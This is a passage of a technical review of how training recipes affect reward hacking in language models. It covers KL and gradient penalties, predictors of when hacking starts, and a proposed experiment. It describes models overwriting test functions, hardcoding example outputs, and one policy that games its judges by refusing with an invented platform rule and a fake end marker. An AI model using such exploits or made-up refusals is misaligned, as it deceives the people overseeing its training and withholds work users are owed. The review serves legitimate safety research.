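Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using Qwen3-4B on the coding task where a response can overwrite run_tests(). They trained for 200 updates and tested the models on 150 held-out problems under four system prompts, one of which told the model not to hack. The table shows averages over three training runs.

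| Training | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, training prompt | Accuracy, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO | 49.8% | 45.4% | 44.0% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.05 | 0% | 40.7% | 40.3% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 0.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% |

A KL penalty of 0.05 removed the hacking, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's under every prompt. It is uncertain how much accuracy was lost relative to ordinary GRPO, because ordinary GRPO's accuracy under the training prompt had a standard deviation of 6.3 points across runs.

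Both papers report these results by coefficient, which only sets the price of each nat of KL divergence. How far a policy moves at that price also depends on the reward it can gain, the learning rate and the number of updates. For the coding task, we can estimate whether 0.05 was a high price. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so with a pass rate of $p$, the gap between a pass and a failure is

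$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;\ge\; 2$$

Going from Qwen3-4B's starting rate of 0.09% to overwriting the tests every time requires a KL divergence of at least 7.0 nats. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for that would be 0.35. Hacking would still increase the net reward on any problem the model could not solve honestly, even if the policy moved several times as far as necessary. The penalty therefore probably worked by keeping the exploit from becoming common within 200 updates, rather than by outweighing the reward for hacking.

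That would explain why the same coefficient failed against the judge. Attempts to overwrite the tests are several updates apart at first, and the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference between them. A judge's errors affect the score of every answer, so the policy can start to exploit them from the first update. Liu and colleagues also trained their policies for up to 1,200 updates. On this reading, a longer run on the coding task at 0.05 could still end in hacking. That would be consistent with the 2022 PPO experiments, where a larger penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

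### Hacking curves from an open replication

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) provides more direct evidence of delay. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, were reproducing an Anthropic experiment with open models. The models solved programming problems in an environment with three exploits, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. The system prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them.

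Four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, were trained with KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack under most of these coefficients. In a wider sweep on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, which added a coefficient of 0.1, smaller coefficients led to faster hacking. The prompt described the exploits, which presumably made them easier to find and would reduce the effect of a KL penalty.

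Golechha and colleagues logged both KL divergence and hacking during training, but their published curves plot hacking against training steps, with one curve for each penalty coefficient. The curves show how the penalty changes when hacking occurs, but not whether hacking takes over at the same KL divergence in each run.

The KL penalty may also have changed the reasoning that accompanied the hacks. Two runs of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, with KL coefficients of 0 and 0.02, reached similar hacking rates, but in the run with the penalty, the model more often reasoned its way towards an honest solution and then submitted a hack anyway. One possible reason is that changing the answer can incur a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning. Changing 500 tokens of reasoning by an average of 0.02 nats each adds 10 nats of KL divergence, while raising a short exploit from 1% of answers to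 100% adds only 4.6. Golechha and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from so few runs, but if the effect is real, a penalty could make hacking harder to spot in the reasoning without making it rarer.

### Staying close under a different prompt

A policy's KL divergence depends on the prompts over which it is averaged. For the last row of their table, Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a system prompt that called it an expert Python programmer, but penalized divergence only on responses it gave without a system prompt. The model could therefore change under the training prompt as long as its default behaviour stayed the same.

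Their reasoning is that a language model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. If training leaves that persona unchanged, a new habit should stay confined to the training prompt. In the coding runs, hacking almost disappeared even under the training prompt, and the model kept the accuracy that GRPO normally adds. Coefficients from 0.01 to 1 all kept hacking at or below 0.7% under the four test prompts, though the larger ones reduced accuracy. Some hacking remained when the prompt explained the exploit and encouraged the model to use it, reaching 7.6% at the smallest coefficient.

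A similar penalty worked differently in supervised training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on demonstrations of reward hacking and applied a forward-KL penalty (averaged over the original model's responses) under the default prompt. The penalty cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but hacking under the training prompt rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the exploit directly, whereas reinforcement learning has to sample it before rewarding it, so a penalty that makes exploits rarer also gives training fewer chances to reinforce them. This fits the estimate that a coefficient of 0.05 was too small to outweigh the reward from hacking.

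Two penalties with the same coefficient of 0.05 both prevented hacking, but only one also prevented most of the learning. The coefficient and the hacking rate were therefore not enough to determine how much useful change each penalty had blocked.

### Penalizing the gradient

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, don't limit distance at all. They penalize the squared length of the policy gradient, so that training maximizes

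$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the model's parameters would change the proxy reward a lot. Penalizing it steers training towards flat maxima, where the reward stays high even if the parameters shift slightly. Calculating the penalty exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters.

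The argument that this reduces hacking depends on similar responses deserving similar true rewards. If a judge rejects a wrong answer but accepts the same answer with different formatting, at least one of those scores must be wrong. A policy at a sharp maximum of the proxy is more likely to produce such pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions with normally distributed noise. Language models don't have such actions, so the paper relies on experiments for the rest of the argument.

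In one experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters solved grade-school maths problems, and a larger Qwen2.5 model judged the answers. The gradient grew as the policy began to exploit the judge, and the true reward collapsed. The collapse did not occur with a gradient penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that their gradient penalty outperformed a KL penalty with learned reward models, rule-based maths rewards and language-model judges. With rule-based rewards, it kept the policy from optimizing the answer format at the expense of correctness.

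They also tested a KL penalty whose reference policy is replaced from time to time during training. Each replacement lets the policy drift further from its starting point, yet training reached flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate. This suggests that distance from the starting point is only a rough indicator of whether the reward model can be trusted.

A gradient penalty has a weakness of its own, which a one-parameter example makes clear. Let $q$ be the exploit rate, related to the parameter by a logistic function, and let an exploit earn 1 and any other response 0. The gradient is then $q(1-q)$, and training maximizes

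$$q - \gamma\, q^2 (1-q)^2$$

With $\gamma = 10$, this objective has a local maximum at an exploit rate of about 6%, falls until about 40%, and then rises to its highest value at 100%. A policy that rarely exploits at first would stop at about 6%, while one that already exploits half the time would continue to 100%. When every response is an exploit, the gradient and the penalty are both zero.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule out flat regions where the proxy is wrong. Overwriting a test function may be such a region, because the exploit works on every problem and in many wordings. A KL penalty would still pull the policy toward the reference model there, even if only weakly. The example also suggests that a gradient penalty would offer less protection after SFT on demonstrations that had already made the exploit common.

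### Longer runs

Liu and colleagues had several long runs in which the proxy and gold scores rose together, but inspecting the outputs revealed hacking. Such runs would have been reassuring if hacking simply increased with the number of updates.

Every policy trained against judges that scored without reasoning first was hacking severely by the end of training. Larger judges delayed the fall in gold score and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues then used judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that reasoned before scoring and had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. With these judges, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy. It rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 updates, then much faster.

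The researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model, and found the same trick in all of them. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits worth changing, the model replied that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a fake marker for the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that banned the request. The gold judge gave this 9 out of 9. Adding rules to the judge's prompt to catch the trick didn't help. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.

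A researcher who stopped the run at 600 updates would probably have missed this refusal strategy, and at 1,200 updates the scores alone would have shown an improvement. The gold judge could not detect the problem because the training judges had learned its weaknesses as well as its standards. A model trained by filtered fine-tuning had earlier settled on a similar refusal, which a second reward model also failed to detect. Both the exploit and the failure to detect it can therefore occur without reinforcement learning.

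The judges' accuracy did not predict which kind of failure would occur. A 14-billion-parameter judge that used rubrics but did not reason scored 89.7 for agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet policies trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge lost gold reward, while those trained against the reasoning judge kept gaining it.

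Hacking doesn't always increase steadily with training. In several of Golechha and colleagues' long runs, reward collapsed to near zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. In one run, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. The researchers have no explanation for the collapses, which may be an artifact of the training algorithm.

The choice of problems also matters. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that easier problems reduced hacking both with and without a monitor that penalized it.

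### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng and colleagues studied the effects of the recipe more systematically, using 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems. They define the onset of hacking as the update at which half of the sampled responses hack, or as the run's last update if hacking never reaches that level.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts the onset without training the target model. For each problem, it keeps the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It works as follows:

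1. The untrained model answers every problem many times, which gives the starting probabilities.
2. At each simulated update, SimHack draws outcomes for the problems that the recipe would use next.
3. It weights each outcome roughly as GRPO would.
4. It adjusts the probabilities on all problems, including those outside the batch, then moves to the next update.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the change in the log-odds of hacking and of correct solutions since the start of training. Apart from a smoothing term, the adjustment is

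$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

Here $\eta_t$ scales with the learning rate, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The term $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes already under way, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Deng and colleagues estimate from real runs how outcomes on one problem affect the others. These effects matter because they can make an exploit found on one problem common on problems where the model has never tried it.

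SimHack, fitted to ten runs of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the median onset of reward hacking for eight recipes on the 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe had an error of 23.5% when compared with five other runs. SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the estimates from real runs.

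Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate. This would be expected if hacking never took over in those runs, since every onset would then be the last update. Without that recipe, SimHack still has the lower average error, at 12.9% compared with 26.9%. SimHack has only been tested on new recipes that use the same pool of problems and the same exploit as the runs it learned from, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

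### Why a higher starting rate can mean a later onset

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hardly hacks before training can discover the exploit and amplify it quickly, while hacking can take substantially longer to take over a model that hacks more at the start.

Under GRPO, hacking may grow more slowly in a model that hacks more often if that model also solves more problems honestly. A passing response gets a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the pass rate on that problem. The weight is about 4.4 when 5% of responses pass and 1 when half do. Honest solutions raise the pass rate, so each successful exploit is reinforced less.

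The starting rate also poorly predicted which exploit would become most common. In a second environment, a response could pass by satisfying only the example tests shown in the prompt. At first, most responses that passed this way were honest but faulty attempts, and few plainly hardcoded the expected outputs, but hardcoding eventually dominated. SimHack traced much of the spread of hardcoding to particular problems, including one about colouring a grid, where the model listed the answers to the examples.

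### Samples, learning rate and problem order

Sampling more responses to each problem can make reward hacking start earlier. Raising the number of responses per problem from the usual 16 to 64 raises the average number of attempts to overwrite the tests in the first batches from 0.23 to 0.92, so training can start rewarding the exploit much sooner. But each update then uses four times as many samples, so which recipe hacks sooner could depend on whether onset is measured in updates or in samples.

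Changing the learning rate also shifts the onset of hacking. SimHack treats a lower rate as a smaller step at each update, so the product of learning rate and update count measures optimization better than the update count alone. The recipe with zero error used a rate of 0.00003, and the others used 0.00007. If hacking did fail to take over under that recipe, cutting the rate by just over half was enough to keep hacking below the threshold for the whole run.

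The order of the problems affects when hacking takes over, even if the amount of training stays the same. Starting with the easiest problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come later, when few correct solutions are left to compete with the exploit. They used SimHack to choose four new orders, and in real runs the model trained 96.6% longer on average before hacking took over than it did with four simpler orders.

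The new orders also improved honest accuracy, measured just before reward hacking began, by a relative 4.7%. Part of that gain may come from the extra updates the model had received by then. The runs used the same problems, scorer and starting model, so the number of updates alone would not have predicted the twofold difference in when hacking began.

### What optimization strength leaves unexplained

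For a given model, scorer and order of problems, stronger optimization usually makes hacking start sooner. In these experiments, a weaker KL penalty and more samples per update both had this effect. Optimization strength therefore helps predict when hacking will begin in a familiar setup, but it is a poor basis for comparing setups.

Some of the remaining variation is due to chance. Ten runs of the same recipe began hacking at such different points that the median onset of five was a poor estimate of the median of the other five. Even with every setting fixed, a single run may be of little use for predicting when the next one will start to hack.

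The starting model made a larger difference. In another part of their replication, Golechha and colleagues trained the four models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the exploits, briefly instruction-tuned them, and then ran reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The prompt no longer mentioned the exploits. Both Olmo models learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. The GPT-OSS models were capable of hacking, since they learned to do it when the prompt also described the exploits.

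Total distance from the pretrained model would probably have given the wrong prediction here. The Olmo models had no post-training before the experiment, while the GPT-OSS models had already gone through OpenAI's full post-training and so had presumably moved much further from their pretrained versions. That earlier training may have made the GPT-OSS models less likely to use an exploit they had only seen described. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

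## Testing distance against the method label in one experiment

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested distance against the method label for one side effect of training, catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns a new task. They found that KL divergence from the starting model predicted how much a model forgot, whether it had learned by SFT or by reinforcement learning.

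### Forgetting on a single curve

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use in separate runs, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation. The language model's reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) runs used the same prompts, with correct answers from stronger models for maths and chemistry. The researchers measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as common sense, instruction following and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had forgotten more than the reinforcement learning models.

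Training language models to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image-recognition network to search for a predictor of forgetting. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so the network could answer correctly in many ways. SFT taught one arbitrary way, such as answering 0 to every even digit, while GRPO could settle on any of them. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

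Forgetting followed the same curve in the SFT and reinforcement learning runs when plotted against KL divergence. A quadratic explained 96% of the variation in the small network and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements. They measured the divergence on prompts from the new task and averaged it over the starting model's outputs, a direction they call forward KL. Averaging over the trained model's outputs instead explained 93% in the small network. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained at most 58%.

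Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the distance while keeping the training supervised, which is stronger evidence than a shared curve. For each digit image, they calculated the distribution over correct answers that was closest to the starting network's. A network trained by SFT on answers drawn from this distribution forgot less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Another, trained by SFT on the reinforcement-learned network's outputs, matched that network on both old and new tasks. So the supervised loss did not cause the extra forgetting, at least in the small network.

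An experiment on the chemistry task tested why reinforcement learning stays closer to the pretrained model. It compared four methods: GRPO, a version of GRPO that ignores failed responses, SFT, and SimPO, a direct preference method that also learns from wrong answers written by another model. The two GRPO methods, which sample from the current model, moved less and forgot less at a given accuracy than the other two. Learning from wrong answers made little difference.

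### The case for on-policy data

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also credit on-policy data, but they doubt that KL divergence fully explains its effect. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. For Llama-3.1-8B on the puzzles, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Gain on the puzzles | Average loss on other tasks |
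|---|---|---|
| SFT on a larger model's answers | 25.5 points | 36.4 points |
| REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method | 7.5 points | −0.8 points |
| GRPO | 60.4 points | −0.5 points |

The negative losses are slight improvements. Models trained with REINFORCE learned much less than those trained with GRPO but forgot just as little, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages can't explain why old skills are preserved. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

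Filtered fine-tuning on samples from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. Resampling from the latest model at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting to little or none, even though the loss was still supervised. In this experiment, how recently the model had generated its training data mattered more than whether the method counted as reinforcement learning.

Chen and colleagues then checked the KL account with two of their smaller models. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every combination of model and task. But when they compared two SFT variants, one trained on answers from the starting model and the other on answers from a larger model, the one with the higher KL forgot less in four of six comparisons. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on general knowledge, for example,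 one variant lost 14.0 points at 3.0 nats and the other lost 11.9 points at 9.2 nats.

These figures are weak evidence against a single curve, because Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. The correlation also pools tasks with very different KL scales, from below 10 nats for some general-knowledge runs to more than 1,000 for some puzzle runs. Still, the figures show that distance explains much less in language models than in the image network.

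Two other papers also count against using the label alone, because both find that forgetting varies within SFT. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model, probably because the Qwen student was more like its teacher. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows in a simplified mathematical model that SFT on new-task data alone eventually erases the old skill, while mixing in old examples preserves it.

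### Distance without a direction

Forgetting and reward hacking are different outcomes. A flawed scorer wrongly rewards particular behaviors, and KL divergence doesn't show which behaviors changed. Suppose a model overwrites its tests in 1% of responses and opens with a greeting in another 1%. Raising either rate to 50% requires a KL divergence of at least 1.6 nats from the starting model, but only overwriting the tests is reward hacking.

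Forgetting may depend less on direction because a model has many old skills, and a large change in almost any direction could damage some of them. This is only a plausible explanation, since Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why larger shifts disrupt old skills.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a simple model of a judge whose flaws lie in particular directions. The judge rates good outputs accurately but overrates some bad outputs that the starting model rarely produces. Its average error therefore looks small on the starting model's responses, but strong optimization would still concentrate on those bad outputs. In experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, they used expert labels to correct the judge before training. Hacking persisted when the labelled samples came from the starting model, but decreased when the samples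 were chosen to cover what an optimized model might produce.

The tendency to stay close to the original model protects old skills but doesn't similarly protect against exploits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under conditions neural networks don't generally meet, policy gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the closest policy that always passes. That policy also sets the ceiling on hacking with a pass-or-fail scorer. Under it, an exploit keeps the share it had among the original model's accepted responses, even if that share was large.

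### The nearest tests with gold reward

No published experiment seems to have run the full test with reward hacking as the outcome. In the closest one, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained 770-million-parameter models with IPO on four preference datasets. The online version sampled pairs from the current model, and the offline version used a fixed set. An 11-billion-parameter preference model supplied the gold reward.

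Both versions overoptimized, but the online version generally performed better at the same KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. Distance combined with whether the data were online therefore predicted performance better than distance alone.

Tang and colleagues also saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new model on them. On three of the four datasets, this did little better than ordinary offline training. The same loss and pairs could therefore give different results depending on the order in which the model trained on the pairs.

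The comparison has one flaw as a test of reward hacking, because the two versions used different scorers. The offline version trained directly on the gold model's labels. The online version optimized against a smaller preference model trained on those labels, so only it could exploit the smaller model's mistakes.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares DPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, on summarization with the same 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% but finished at 21.0%, while DPO's peaked at 52.3% and finished at 49.2%. The paper reports no KL figures for this comparison, so Dr. GRPO may have hacked more because of its method or because it had optimized harder.

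Methods can earn different true rewards at the same KL even when the scorer isn't flawed. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) measured true reward and KL every 100 updates in 22 runs on a sentiment task. DPO achieved more true reward at a given KL than PPO did, even when PPO trained on the true reward. A gap between methods can therefore come from changes that increase KL without increasing true reward, rather than from reward hacking. To tell these apart, the test needs to count exploits directly as well as measure true reward.

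### A design for the test

Countdown-Code would be a suitable setting because it distinguishes passing the tests from solving the puzzle, and Khalifa and colleagues have released the environment and its code. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct would be a good starting model because it learned to hack there without contaminated SFT. All runs would start from the same checkpoint, and a single gold check would determine which responses were correct.

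The experiment would train this checkpoint in five ways:

- GRPO, with several learning rates and KL penalties, including no penalty.
- REINFORCE, as another policy gradient method.
- Iterated filtering, which repeats filtered fine-tuning from the updated model.
- A direct preference method, using pairs of passing and failing responses that the starting model wrote and the scorer labelled.
- SFT on demonstrations from another model, with one dataset free of exploits and others containing a known share.

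The test predicts hacking for a method left out of the fit, so it needs REINFORCE as a second reinforcement learning method. If GRPO were the only one, leaving it out would remove all the data for estimating the effect of the "reinforcement learning" label. With both methods included, data from each can help predict hacking under the other.

Everything else should match where possible. For example, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses the same prompts, number of responses per prompt, batch size, optimizer and KL penalty for GRPO and filtered fine-tuning, so the two methods differ only in their update rule and in whether they use failed responses. Matching the methods this way would remove several of the differences that Chaudhry had to leave unexplained, including the learning rate and the number of samples.

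Four levels of optimization strength with five random seeds each would make 100 runs, fewer than a third as many as Deng and colleagues used to study when hacking begins. The researchers should save checkpoints throughout each run, closely spaced at first because an exploit can spread within a few dozen updates. At every checkpoint, they would sample responses to the same held-out puzzles and record how many passed, how many were correct and how many were exploits.

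They would then fit three models of the hacking rate $H$:

$$\text{label only:}\quad \operatorname{logit}(H) = a_M$$
$$\text{strength only:}\quad \operatorname{logit}(H) = a + f(S)$$
$$\text{both:}\quad \operatorname{logit}(H) = a_M + f(S)$$

Here $\operatorname{logit}(H)$ is the log-odds of hacking, $M$ is the label (supervised or reinforcement learning), $S$ is optimization strength and $f$ is a smooth curve. The researchers would fit each model to four methods and predict the hacking rate of the fifth, leaving out each method in turn. They should compute error bars by resampling whole runs, since checkpoints from the same run are not independent. They would run the whole comparison three times, measuring $S$ first as KL divergence, then as proxy gain and then as the number of samples scored. The number of updates would be a poor measure of $S$ because an update means something different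 in each method.

KL divergence was not comparable between PPO and best-of-n sampling in experiments by Gao and colleagues. The sample count includes batches that don't update the model, because a GRPO group produces no gradient when every response in it gets the same reward.

Proxy gain partly includes the outcome, reward hacking, because every response a pass-or-fail scorer accepts is either correct or a hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measures correct responses and hacks separately in GRPO runs that start from two SFT checkpoints and train against a flawed answer checker.

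| Starting checkpoint | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| N40 | 69.5% to 99.4% | 30.5% to 2.2% | 39.0% to 97.2% |
| N20 | 80.5% to 98.8% | 31.2% to 0.5% | 49.3% to 98.3% |

The N20 run gained 18 points of proxy reward, compared with 30 for the N40 run, but ended with slightly more hacking. It had started with more wrong responses that were accepted. In both runs, much of the new hacking replaced correct answers, so it didn't increase proxy reward. To test whether proxy gain predicts hacking, the researchers should use its value at one checkpoint to predict hacking at a later one, and do the same with the other measures.

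### What each result would favour

Suppose models are trained with GRPO, REINFORCE, the direct preference method and iterated filtering at the same optimization strength. If all four hack in about 40% of responses, the method label adds little to the prediction. The label matters if the models trained with the two policy gradient methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, hack in 40% of responses and the other two hack in 10%.

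| Result on the methods left out | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| Strength alone predicts as well as strength and label together | Optimization strength |
| The label reduces the error even at equal strength | Method label |
| Proxy gain or samples scored predicts well, but KL does not | Selection by the scorer, rather than distance |
| Iterated filtering hacks like GRPO, and fixed preference pairs do not | On-policy data |
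| Neither strength nor the label predicts well | Other factors, such as the exploits in the data |

SFT on clean demonstrations would best separate distance from selection, because a distance account would predict substantial hacking and a selection account almost none. SFT on contaminated demonstrations would test the selection account, since it could produce hacking even if the scorer never compared responses. Neither result would be strong evidence about reinforcement learning, so the analysis should also report results without the SFT runs.

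If the label did help predict hacking, the researchers could replace it with two facts about each method: whether it samples from the current model and whether it learns from failures. This would show whether the "reinforcement learning" label helped only because it reflects one of these facts. They should also repeat the test with another scorer, because a curve fitted to an exploit that works on every puzzle may not predict hacking when each exploit works on only a few.

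### Errors in estimating KL divergence

The test could give the wrong answer if it measured KL badly, especially if the error differed between methods. No one can add up the probabilities of every possible response, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common formulas, which they apply to each token and sum over the response:

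$$K_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \qquad\qquad K_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

Both are correct on average, but $K_3$ is usually less noisy. Suppose training raises an exploit's frequency from 1% to 50% of responses and doesn't otherwise change the model's behaviour.

| Estimator | Value on an exploit | Value on another response | Average | Standard deviation |
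|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 | 2.30 |
| $K_3$ | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 | 1.32 |

With 100 samples, the standard error is 0.23 nats for $K_1$ and 0.13 for $K_3$. But $K_3$ can be too low when nearly all responses are exploits. If 99.99% are, the true divergence is 4.6 nats. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 responses will then contain only exploits, and in those samples $K_3$ gives 3.6 nats while $K_1$ gives 4.6. $K_3$ is still correct on average because the remaining samples include a non-exploit response, which adds a very large value. In a long response, the shortfall in $K_3$ can approach one nat at every token where the trained model's probability is close to one and the reference policy's is low. Researchers should therefore report both estimates and investigate any checkpoint where they disagree.

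An accurate estimate of the divergence can still give a biased gradient when used as a penalty. Shah and colleagues found that only subtracting $K_1$ from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding $K_1$ to the loss has no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a constant from every reward has none. GRPO normally adds $K_3$ to the loss. This trained stably in their experiments but does not penalize the intended divergence. The penalty coefficient therefore doesn't reliably indicate how strongly a run was constrained, and the analysis should use the measured divergence instead.

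The direction of the divergence determines whether taking up a habit that the starting model almost never had counts more than dropping one that was common.

| Change in the habit | Averaged over the trained model's outputs | Averaged over the starting model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01% to 50% | 3.9 nats | 0.7 nats |
| From 50% to 0.01% | 0.7 nats | 3.9 nats |

Distance averaged over the starting model's outputs predicted forgetting slightly better than distance averaged over the trained model's outputs, perhaps because forgetting resembles dropping a common habit. Reward hacking instead involves taking up a rare exploit, so averaging over the trained model's outputs gives a better main measure than the one used in the forgetting experiment.

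Dividing KL by response length could also change which method seems to have moved further. At 0.02 nats per token, a policy that writes 200 tokens is 4 nats from its starting point, and one that writes 1,000 tokens is 20 nats away. This matters when comparing GRPO with filtered fine-tuning on passes, because GRPO can lengthen wrong answers and the fine-tuning does not. The whole-response value, not the per-token value, limits how often a policy can use an exploit. Researchers should report response length alongside it, since much of the divergence in a long answer may be unrelated to hacking.

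The choice of prompts used to measure KL divergence also matters. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old skills than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence. This is not a clear counterexample to the single curve, because they measured KL on prompts that tested the old skills, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used prompts from the new task. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT checkpoint, so the two models were successive stages of training rather than alternatives.

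The main KL measurement should use the same held-out puzzles, system prompt and sampling temperature as the exploit count. A second measurement on ordinary requests would show whether the model had changed more widely. Averaging the two measurements could hide a large change on the puzzles, because a model that overwrites tests may still answer ordinary requests almost exactly as before.
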